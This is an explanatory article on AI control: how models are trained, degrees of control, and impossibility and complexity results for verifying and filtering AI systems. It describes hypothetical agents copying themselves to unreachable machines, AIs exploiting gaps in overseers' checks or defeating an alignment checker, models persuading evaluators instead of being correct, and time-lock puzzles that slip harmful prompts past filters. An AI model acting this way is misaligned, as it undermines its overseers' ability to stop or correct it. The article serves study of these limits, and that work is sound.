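# Can People Keep Near-Complete Control of Advanced AI, and Should Research on It Be Funded Like the Manhattan Project?

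## What it means to control an AI system

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to stop, correct or redirect it. The AI control problem is how to keep that ability as the systems grow more capable than the people in charge of them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines might "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, treat his remark as the start of a line of thought that drew only scattered attention until the 2000s. It reached a wide public in March 2023, when thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to advanced AI development, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes, described systems that "not even their creators" could understand,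 predict or reliably control.

People now ask how much control is technically achievable and whether governments should pay for research on it. Several writers want governments to fund this research as the United States once funded the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. The answers to both questions depend on how developers make these systems, which don't fit the usual picture of a computer program.

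### How developers make a model

People write the code for ordinary software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. If the app charges the tip twice, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it.

A modern AI model is a neural network and has no such lines. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The model receives a sentence or an image as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces an answer. People write the program that runs this arithmetic, but it is short and much the same from one model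 to another. A particular model's abilities come from its weights.

Developers do choose the data, which is largely text and images from across the internet, and they filter out duplicates and some harmful material. They also choose the architecture, the arrangement of the units, which today is nearly always a version of a design called the transformer. Finally, they choose a training signal, a rule that scores the model's output. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model typically predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions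 of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced high-scoring outputs and weakens whatever produced low-scoring ones. The scores may come from human judges or, where possible, from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs. Finally, the developers build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models with a chat window, filters and web access. Adding software that lets a model plan, use tools and carry out tasks by itself turns it into an AI agent.

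No one writes an AI system's weights by hand. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. The comparison is fair, and growing a system this way does make control harder to establish, but it doesn't rule control out. Amodei adds that people understand many things, including economies, in principle but not in detail, and sometimes control them anyway.

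Developers can try to correct a model's behaviour by changing the data or the training signal, training it again, and checking the result. The signal is a score, and a model can earn a high score in ways its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it right more often. The score in that experiment was a poor measure of the goal, but a model can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location.

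### Alignment and superintelligence

Failures like these are failures of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The UK government, which funds alignment research, similarly defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended" in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Attempts to be more exact run into trouble quickly. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected dozens of definitions for a paper on whether control is possible at all (Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*). One of them, by a writer named Worley, is mathematical. Let *X* be a set of possible choices, let *U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) be the value that humanity puts on choice *x*, and let *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the value that the AI's decisions put on it. The AI is aligned over *X* if,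 for every pair *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*).

The formula means that whenever people rank *y* at least as high as *x*, so does the machine. Worley recognized that humanity may have no consistent ranking, in which case *U*<sub>H</sub> does not exist. A second problem is that an AI that gives every choice the same value satisfies the formula, so the definition rules out a machine that works against people but not one that is useless to them.

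In everyday use, the word "alignment" is applied even more loosely. Jha and colleagues identify three ideals that go by that name. Under the most modest, an AI is aligned if it does its tasks reliably, so a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned. Other researchers look at effects on society, since a recommendation system may do exactly what its owner wants and still polarise its users. A third group calls a powerful future system aligned if it does not work towards outcomes people would reject, and in particular does not take over. These aims can conflict. Training a model not to invent facts also makes it more competent, and people who fear a takeover may object to that unless it comes with specific safeguards. The debate about control is mostly about takeover, so a good record of everyday reliability does little to resolve it.

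Most of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of the proposals instead refer to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a looser term for AI that matches people across most tasks. The difference matters for control because a supervisor can check the work of an equal, but it is an open question whether anyone can check the work of something much cleverer.

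### Degrees of control

"Under control" can mean very different things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from leaving the degree unstated. Three degrees are worth keeping apart:

- **Full control**: people can stop, correct or redirect the system in every situation, with no exceptions.
- **Near-complete control**: people can do so in all but a stated, very small share of situations, including situations nobody tested.
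- **Partial control**: people have lowered the chance or the harm of failures, without making them negligible.

A single counterexample disproves a claim of full control. A claim of near-complete control allows for some failures, but it has to specify how many, and that figure must hold even in circumstances that no tester thought of. A low failure rate is also not enough to show that control is adequate, because it doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose that a company's agents take ten million actions a day and that people can stop or reverse all but one in a million. Ten actions a day then escape control. If these are misfiled invoices, the harm is small, but it could be serious if one of them is an agent copying itself to a computer that the agent's owners cannot reach.

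That is roughly what separates a malfunction from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. If people notice a mistake and undo it, they are still in control. Yampolskiy holds that for dangers to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". If that is true, partial control would be close to worthless where it matters most.

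Control also depends on which people are meant. A developer, a paying user and a government may want different things from the same system, and Yampolskiy points out that if any random user can direct an AI, its developer does not control it. The definitions above require that the people with legitimate authority over a system be able to make it stop, but they leave open who has that authority, which is a question for law.

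### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it tries to do

There are two kinds of control. Capability control limits the harm a system can do. Developers may confine it to an isolated computer, add an off switch, or set tripwires that halt it when it does something forbidden. Motivational control shapes what the system tries to do, so that it would cause no harm even without those restraints. Researchers can say a system "tries" to achieve a result if its outputs keep pushing towards that result, whether or not the system is conscious.

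The two families act on different parts of the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for people to lose control, a system needs the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Alignment training works on the propensity, while confinement works on the opportunity, which depends heavily on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to undermine control, but an agent with an account at a cloud computing company could, in principle, rent machines and run copies of itself.

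Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure, and thinks that motivational control probably has to be built in at the design stage. Confinement tends to weaken because a perfectly confined AI is of little use. Its owners have a reason to widen its permissions, and each new permission restores some of the opportunity for harm that confinement removed. Motivational control has a different weakness, which is that someone has to find out whether it worked. A developer unsure whether its system is aligned will want both kinds of control, because good restraints might keep a misaligned system from doing harm, even though an aligned one might not need them.

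Some specialists use "control" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the word for monitoring a system and intervening once it is in use, and treats alignment separately. The funding argument depends on a wider sense of "control" that also includes alignment.

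### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy explains how much control a person keeps over a machine with its own judgment by using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who calls out, "Please stop the car!"

Under *explicit* control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a highway. The passenger decides everything, and so may accidentally end up stopped in fast traffic. Under *implicit* control, the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. The passenger still decides that it stops, but the software chooses where and when. Under *aligned* control, the software treats the request as evidence of what the passenger wants, infers that it is probably a restroom, and drives on to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, the passenger says nothing, and the car drives to a gym because its software has concluded that the passenger would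 benefit from a workout.

Each step removes some of the danger of taking people too literally, but also moves a decision from the person to the machine. By the last step, the passenger may be healthier but has made none of the decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to an AI, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety. This is part of a larger argument that advanced AI is uncontrollable.

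The four types grade how freely the machine interprets a command, but mostly leave out what happens when the person objects. Suppose a car uses its own judgment to head for the rest stop, then pulls over when the passenger says "No, here". The passenger still has full control, which requires only that the person can make the final decision. If the car drives on regardless, the passenger has lost that control, even if the car had good reasons. Letting the machine use its judgment while a person can overrule it seems a comfortable middle position for a car. It becomes less comfortable as the machine's judgment surpasses the person's, because someone who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one may keep the power to overrule the machine without knowing when to use it.

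### The argument for a very large research programme

Proposals to fund AI control research like the Manhattan Project appeared soon after the open letter. In May 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* repeated a call that its author had just made in Politico. The same month, a writer in Salon proposed a "San Francisco Project" to work out how to build safe AI, citing Apollo and the International Space Station as further models. Around the time Donald Trump returned to the US presidency, the technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt called for a Manhattan Project for alignment in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, arguing that nobody knows how to keep the technology under human control.

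It is easy to confuse these with proposals to *build* advanced AI on the same scale. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme to develop AGI, which is a different project and to some eyes the opposite one. Put in its general form, the argument for funding control runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI is coming, possibly including superintelligence.
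2. Losing control of it could be catastrophic.
3. Developers do not understand their systems well enough to control them fully.
4. Research can raise the degree of control.
5. So governments should fund that research on the scale of the atomic or lunar programmes, even if full control is unattainable.

Disagreement about Premise 1 is now more about dates and limits than direction. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. Experts are divided on Premise 2. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Premise 3 has the widest support, including from the heads of AI companies, although people differ on how much understanding is needed for control.

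Premise 4 has both firm critics and official support. Yampolskiy accepts that research may produce "Safer AI" but denies that this would be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks today's training and control methods will probably be insufficient for future systems, and funds research in the hope of finding better ones. Its programme has £27 million in total, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a tiny amount compared with the historical programmes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back.

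The fifth statement, the conclusion, draws the most varied opposition. It does not follow from the other four alone, since research might help but be unable to absorb so much money, or a government might have a better use for it. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of US economic output a year each. Chessen and Martell want a national AI effort to follow Apollo's open, civilian model, and think a secretive one like the Manhattan Project would destroy public trust. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Others would prioritise slowing development over increasing funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to solve the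 problems it brings, and a co-author, Thomas Larsen, suggested spreading its development over many years, "maybe a decade or so".

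## Arguments and proofs that full control is impossible

Research can increase control only as far as is mathematically possible, and Yampolskiy thinks researchers should have looked for that limit before they started. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't of a kind known to be unsolvable before they put resources into it. Yampolskiy searched for academic publications on whether the control problem is solvable, but found only blog posts and forum comments, with opinions on both sides instead of proofs. Baumann, for example, put the chance of successful alignment at about 90%, then lowered it to about 80% to account for other people's disagreement.

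Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, as saying that people use "impossible" in two senses. It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can just mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky had often called the problem impossible, and said that he had always meant the second. He also pointed out that a claim of the first kind covers every possible design for a mind and every approach that anyone will ever think of, so a single working example would refute it.

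Yampolskiy tries to show that full control is impossible in the first sense. Some of his arguments are informal, while other researchers have proved theorems about what a computer can check.

### The argument from superior intelligence

Yampolskiy grants that people can completely control some AI, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which they can verify from its source code. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chooses it because anyone who could control that system could also control the easier ones. That is true, but a proof that nobody can control it would leave open whether people can control the systems that come before it, or a superintelligence that cannot rewrite itself.

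His case rests mainly on the gap in ability between people and advanced AI. If people could predict every move of a much smarter system, they could make those moves themselves, and the system would not be smarter than they are. An explanation simple enough for people to follow would have to leave out part of the system's reasoning. Verification has the same problem, because the people checking the system would have to consider plans they could not have thought of.

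Yampolskiy supports this with a result from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot regulate one.

The theorem concerns the best possible regulator, though, and stopping, correcting or redirecting a system may require much less. Someone playing chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves but can switch it off at any point, because the program does nothing to protect itself. A superintelligence that worked against its overseers might use its greater ability to foresee and prevent a shutdown. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, think people have one key advantage, since they design the system and so choose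 its goals. The gap in ability does not show whether developers can reliably make that choice, which is a question about alignment.

Yampolskiy also offers something closer to a formal proof, which covers the four types of control from the self-driving car example. Against explicit control, in which the machine does exactly what it is told, he uses the paradoxical order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. The logic is sound, but it proves only that no machine can obey every order that someone could phrase. It does not rule out a machine that always obeys the order "Stop," which is not self-contradictory.

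Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown wiser together. The machine would serve these imagined wiser people, whose values might appal people alive today. People alive today would then have neither control nor safety. This is a good objection to handing over all decisions. But Yampolskiy also allows that a system between these two extremes could be very useful and carry only limited risk, so his argument, even if it succeeds completely, is compatible with a good deal of control.

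### A perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem

A more rigorous argument comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out in principle. Its best-known result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program isn't enough to settle this, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might stop the next day.

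Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed, called *Halts*. Someone could then write a second program, *Contrary*, that takes any program's code and uses *Halts* to check whether that program stops when its input is its own code. If the result is "it stops", *Contrary* goes into an endless loop, and if the result is "it runs forever", *Contrary* stops. When *Contrary* runs on its own code, either result from *Halts* is wrong, so *Halts* cannot exist.

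Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this to argue against perfect containment; the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. They assume away the practical difficulties. Imagine that people can define harm precisely and can write flawless control software. What they would still need is a detector, *Harm*, that takes any program and input and reports whether running the one on the other will harm people. The argument against it takes five steps:

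1. Suppose that *Harm* exists and always gives the right answer in finite time.
2. Take any program *P* and any input *x*. Build an agent that first runs *P* on *x*, sealed off from the world, and then, if that run finishes, does something harmful.
3. The agent does harm if *P* stops on *x*. If *P* never stops, the agent never reaches its second instruction and does no harm.
4. Ask *Harm* about this agent. The answer "harmful" means that *P* stops on *x*, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
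5. *Harm* has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary *P* and *x*. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so *Harm* does not exist.

The argument requires the detector to judge the agent correctly, even if the agent exists only on paper and is never run. It also assumes that the superintelligence can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, takes in data as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one way to harm people that takes a finite time.

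The definition of containment matters more than any of these. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A strategy that blocks everything meets the first half of that definition without any computation. The theorem rules out a strategy that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. A strategy that also blocks some harmless programs is still possible, and the practical question is how many it would have to block.

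### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same obstacle affects almost every question about what programs do, not only questions about harm. His theorem covers any property that depends on a program's behaviour rather than on how someone wrote it, and that is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem applies to "never prints a password" and "is aligned", which describe behaviour, but not to the number of lines in a program, which anyone can count from its text.

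The proof reuses the trick of the harmful agent. It starts with a program that clearly behaves badly and adds an instruction to run *P* on *x* first. If *P* never stops, the new program does nothing, which counts as safe. If *P* stops, the new program behaves badly. Deciding whether the new program is safe therefore means solving the halting problem.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that carries a copy of the alignment checker, runs the checker on its own code, and misbehaves if approved, so the checker cannot be right about that AI.

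*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the same limit in general terms. It defines an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe behaviour, and a universal verifier as an algorithm that decides whether any given program computes one of those functions. The paper counts a system as unsafe if it commits even one violation on one input, which is the standard that full control requires.

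Rice's theorem also applies to more forgiving standards, such as "misbehaves on at most one in a million of the possible inputs up to a thousand characters long". This property concerns behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, so no procedure can certify even near-complete control for every program. The problem comes from requiring one checker to handle every program, and dropping that requirement avoids it.

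### What undecidability leaves open

People often prove things about particular programs. For example, a short proof can show that a program that reads two numbers and prints their sum will never leak a password. Turing and Rice ruled out a method that works for every program, but their results don't prevent a developer from writing one system together with a proof about it.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to make containment look hopeless now shows that a problem can be undecidable in general but solvable in particular cases. Among very simple machines of a given size that eventually stop, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it is a busy beaver. When they wrote, the record-holder among machines with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained that nobody had proved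 would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable. The example gives limited comfort, because difficulty rises steeply with size. By 2010 someone had found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

A developer could therefore allow only systems that come with a proof of safety. Some harmless systems will never get one, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states. This limit is tolerable for controlling AI because society does not need to run every harmless program, only some useful ones that it can trust.

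In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues build on this. They accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI is undecidable, and propose that developers start from a small set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Developers could build infinitely many systems with guarantees this way. Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be guaranteed to halt.

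The undecidability proofs all depend on programs that might run forever, but an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and compare each output with a rule for acceptable behaviour. Whether the network always follows the rule is therefore decidable, but trying every input is impractical. At *L* = 300, about the length of a short sentence stored as text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

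Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding arrangement. Instead of checking every output in advance, the system applies the rule to each output as it appears and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. It therefore never emits an output that the rule forbids, but its safety depends on the rule, which they call the judge and assume is available. A judge that looks for numbers outside a permitted range is easy to write, but building one that can tell whether computer code or a business plan will eventually hurt someone is a large part of the original problem.

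Agents bring back the possibility of running forever. A chatbot stops when it finishes its answer or reaches a length limit set by its operators, but an agent feeds its own output back in and continues. Melo and colleagues point out that running a model that always halts in such a loop can produce a system that isn't guaranteed to halt. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide can carry out any computation a computer can if it is applied repeatedly to its own output. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This is a sensible precaution, but the agent could still do damage before it halts, or start another program that has no such limit.

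One objection to these proofs is that real computers have finite memory, so in theory everything about them is decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that a computer with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states, and that checking them all would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. Finite memory therefore makes the check possible in theory, but it would still take far too much computation. They suggest a realistic limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps, whereas a single megabit of memory allows about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states.

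Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered and rejected such restrictions. They note that engineers verify limited kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems, but argue that people would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which do not fit within such limits. This argument is about usefulness and is weaker than their proof. They also concede that people run billions of unverified programs every day and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence could extend to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

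### The cost of checking

Even when a question is decidable, answering it may take too long. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A method is "polynomial", which roughly means practical, if doubling the problem's size multiplies the work by some fixed factor. If each unit added to the problem's size doubles the work, the method soon becomes too slow to use.

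Many important problems belong to NP, a class of yes-or-no questions where every yes has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether any input in a given range makes the network misbehave, because the bad input is the evidence. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

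In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once every unit's setting is known, the network reduces to additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and the check is easy. The check is hard without the settings because the number of possible combinations doubles with every unit. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), all the previously studied checking problems become easy if the units simply pass on their input.

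*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that checking a neural network stays NP-complete even when no layer has more than four units, as long as the network can have many layers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* ties the difficulty of a question to how many times it switches between "there is" and "for every". Asking whether there is a bad input involves no switch, but asking whether there is a secret trigger that makes the network misbehave for every message containing it involves one, which puts that question in a class that theorists believe is harder. The known results for transformers are worse. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking simple properties of an idealised transformer can require memory that grows exponentially.

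All of these are worst-case results. They prove that some instances of a problem are hard, but the instances of interest could still be easy. In the same paper as their hardness proof, for example, Katz and colleagues introduced a checking tool and used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Those networks have 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations, but the tool could rule out most of them in bulk. Today's language models are vastly larger, and nobody knows whether they resemble the easy instances or the hard ones.

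### Proofs about verifying alignment

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, applies complexity theory to AI safety and concludes that alignment by machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour, but that to teach a model those rules they would need examples covering every case, which requires already knowing the rules. The premise that the examples must cover every case is doubtful, because learning extends from some cases to others. Children learn what counts as rude without a complete set of examples. They also make mistakes, so Yao's argument counts against perfect safety through machine learning, but not against very good safety.

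The most solid of Yao's theorems concerns verification. Someone could build a system that acts safely when a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables comes out true, and unsafely when it comes out false. That system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations of its variables. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a well-known hard problem. It is complete for coNP, the mirror image of the class NP, because a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no. Checking perfect safety is therefore just as hard for any AI flexible enough to contain such formulas.

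The proof supports less than Yao's claim that the barrier also holds for non-zero error rates. If the formula fails for even one combination, the system misbehaves on at least one input in 2<sup>*m*</sup>. The proof shows that it is hard to tell an error rate of zero from one of 2<sup>–*m*</sup>, so it applies only to tolerances smaller than 2<sup>–*m*</sup>. That threshold shrinks as the system becomes more complex.

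Yao thinks powerful AI will need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and places this requirement well inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But that region includes only tolerances below 2<sup>–*m*</sup>, so one in a billion falls inside it only if *m* is 29 or less. A computer can easily try all 2<sup>29</sup> inputs, about 540 million. Checking every input becomes unrealistic at around *m* = 80, by which point the theorem covers only tolerances below about one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Larger tolerances can be checked by random testing instead. About three billion randomly chosen tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the tests resemble real use.

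That proviso matters, and so does the number of decisions a system makes. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error per billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. That would be far too often if every error were a catastrophe. Near-complete control at that speed might require an error rate far lower than testers could confirm by sampling, even if that rate is nowhere near the region the theorem covers.

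In another theorem, Yao claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a network's weights, so training would have no chance of finding one. The proof has a gap because it relies on a network's safety margin changing smoothly with its weights, yet claims that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. If the margin changes smoothly, a comfortably safe network stays safe under a small enough change. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 0.372% had a hazard rate below the chosen limit of 1%, which is a small share but well above zero. Developers also do not choose weights at random, so the share of possible systems that are safe is not the chance that training will find one.

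Yao has a better argument for taking worst cases seriously. Ordinary software meets bad cases by chance, so a method that usually works is good enough. A capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the cases in which its overseers' checks fail. That difference is real, but the argument confuses the worst *input* a finished system might meet, which a clever adversary may well find, with the worst *network* to verify, which is what the complexity theorems are about. Developers have some say over which networks they build, and could favour designs that are easy to check. But a misaligned AI that could influence its own training or design its successor might also make the resulting network hard to check.

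Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, gives a more careful account of what an alignment certificate could be. An ideal one would be sound, so that no misaligned system ever receives it. It would be complete, so that every aligned system receives it, and it would cover every possible input. It would also be tractable, meaning that the check takes polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no procedure can do all of this, but that any two of the requirements are compatible:

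- **Sound and complete, but slow.** Exhaustive solvers like the one that Katz and colleagues built give exact answers, and in the worst case take exponentially long.
- **Sound and fast, but incomplete.** A check can cover a limited range of inputs, or answer "don't know" when it cannot reach a verdict.
- **Complete and fast, but unsound.** Scoring a model's answers with another model, as developers do in training, works on any system but sometimes approves a bad one.

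A small experiment illustrates the second option. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checking method, interval bound propagation, calculates a cautious lower bound on the network's output over a whole range of inputs, so it never certifies a range wrongly. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the required region but was inconclusive at 64% and above. For the whole region, the lower bound was only 0.0002. The experiment shows the trade-off well but not the underlying hardness, since a slower, exact solver should have little trouble with 32 units. The network was also right on only 95% of test points, so part of the failure to certify may reflect real errors.

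Agarwal's revised proof has two barriers, the computational one and a statistical one. The statistical barrier applies to a checker that tries inputs without reading the network's weights. In Agarwal's worked example, a sound checker that tries *n* inputs must leave at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the cases uncertified. With a million inputs, that minimum is about one in two million. This rules out completeness, but a gap that small would matter little for near-complete control. Real checkers may leave far larger gaps, and a checker that could read the weights would not face this limit.

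Agarwal also recognises that today's language models are not strictly equivalent to a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, so undecidability does not apply to them directly. Agarwal's most awkward point for anyone who wants guarantees is that nobody has a formal definition of alignment to check a system against. Without one, the statement that a system is "99% aligned" has no meaning. This is somewhat less of a problem for control, because "the system stopped when the operator told it to" is much easier to define than "the system shares human values".

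*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* models the attempt to capture all those values as an exchange of messages between people and AI systems, which continues until they approximately agree on a list of objectives. When there are enough objectives or participants, the communication required becomes a burden that no amount of computing power can remove. The model allows for approximate agreement and a small chance of failure, so this result applies to near-complete alignment as well. But the paper also gives methods that reach agreement, and recommends a shorter list of objectives. A developer who aims first for reliable stopping and correction already has a short list.

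### Limits on filtering

Since nobody can verify a large model completely, companies put filters around it. One filter checks each prompt and blocks dangerous requests, and another checks the answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no such filter can make certain models safe.

The main theorem assumes that the filter does much less computation than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run, and someone would have to make sure that it was aligned. The theorem also assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker could use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. The model does enough computation to uncover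 the request, but the filter does too little to uncover it and cannot even detect that the prompt contains anything unusual.

The model in the proof is designed to look for hidden messages and act on them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that equally contrived-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. They also prove stronger versions, in which the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. In these versions, the attack defeats any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one more powerful than the model.

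Filtering the answers is hard for a related reason. Ball and colleagues describe a situation in which no efficient filter can distinguish a model's harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter does more computation than the model. Their definition of harm is artificial because it depends on a hidden message that the filter cannot read. Harm can also be hard to see in more ordinary cases, such as a long business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so, but the theorem does not establish how common these cases are.

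These results differ from the verification theorems in how often failures occur. Yao's hard cases may involve a single bad input among 2<sup>*m*</sup>. In Ball and colleagues' construction, an attacker can produce harmful prompts at will, so even near-complete control fails if filters are the only protection. Ball and colleagues conclude that external safeguards alone cannot make a model safe, and that people need access to its architecture and weights. This is a reason to study the inside of models, but it doesn't prove that control is hopeless.

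A follow-up, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), considers filters together with training that is "support-preserving", meaning that any output the model could produce before the training remains possible afterwards. Such training can make a harmful answer extremely rare but never impossible, so it cannot provide full control. Whether it can provide near-complete control depends on how rare the answer becomes and whether an attacker can make it common again.

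### Which degree of control each result affects

Few of these results count against near-complete control as well as full control, and those that do come with conditions.

| Source | What it establishes | For which systems | Degree of control affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, "Disobey!" paradox | No machine can obey every possible order | Any machine that takes orders literally | Neither, if control means stopping, correcting and redirecting |
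| Alfonseca and colleagues; Rice's theorem | No single procedure can judge the behaviour of every program | Arbitrary programs with unlimited memory | Both, for a universal checker; neither, for a system with its own proof |
| Katz and colleagues; *Iterated Narrow Networks* | Exact checking is NP-complete | ReLU networks, in the worst case | Full control |
| Yao | Checking is coNP-complete for tolerances below 2<sup>–*m*</sup> | Systems that can contain any formula with *m* variables | Full control |
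| Agarwal | No certificate can be sound, complete and fast | Systems that must be safe on every possible input | Full control |
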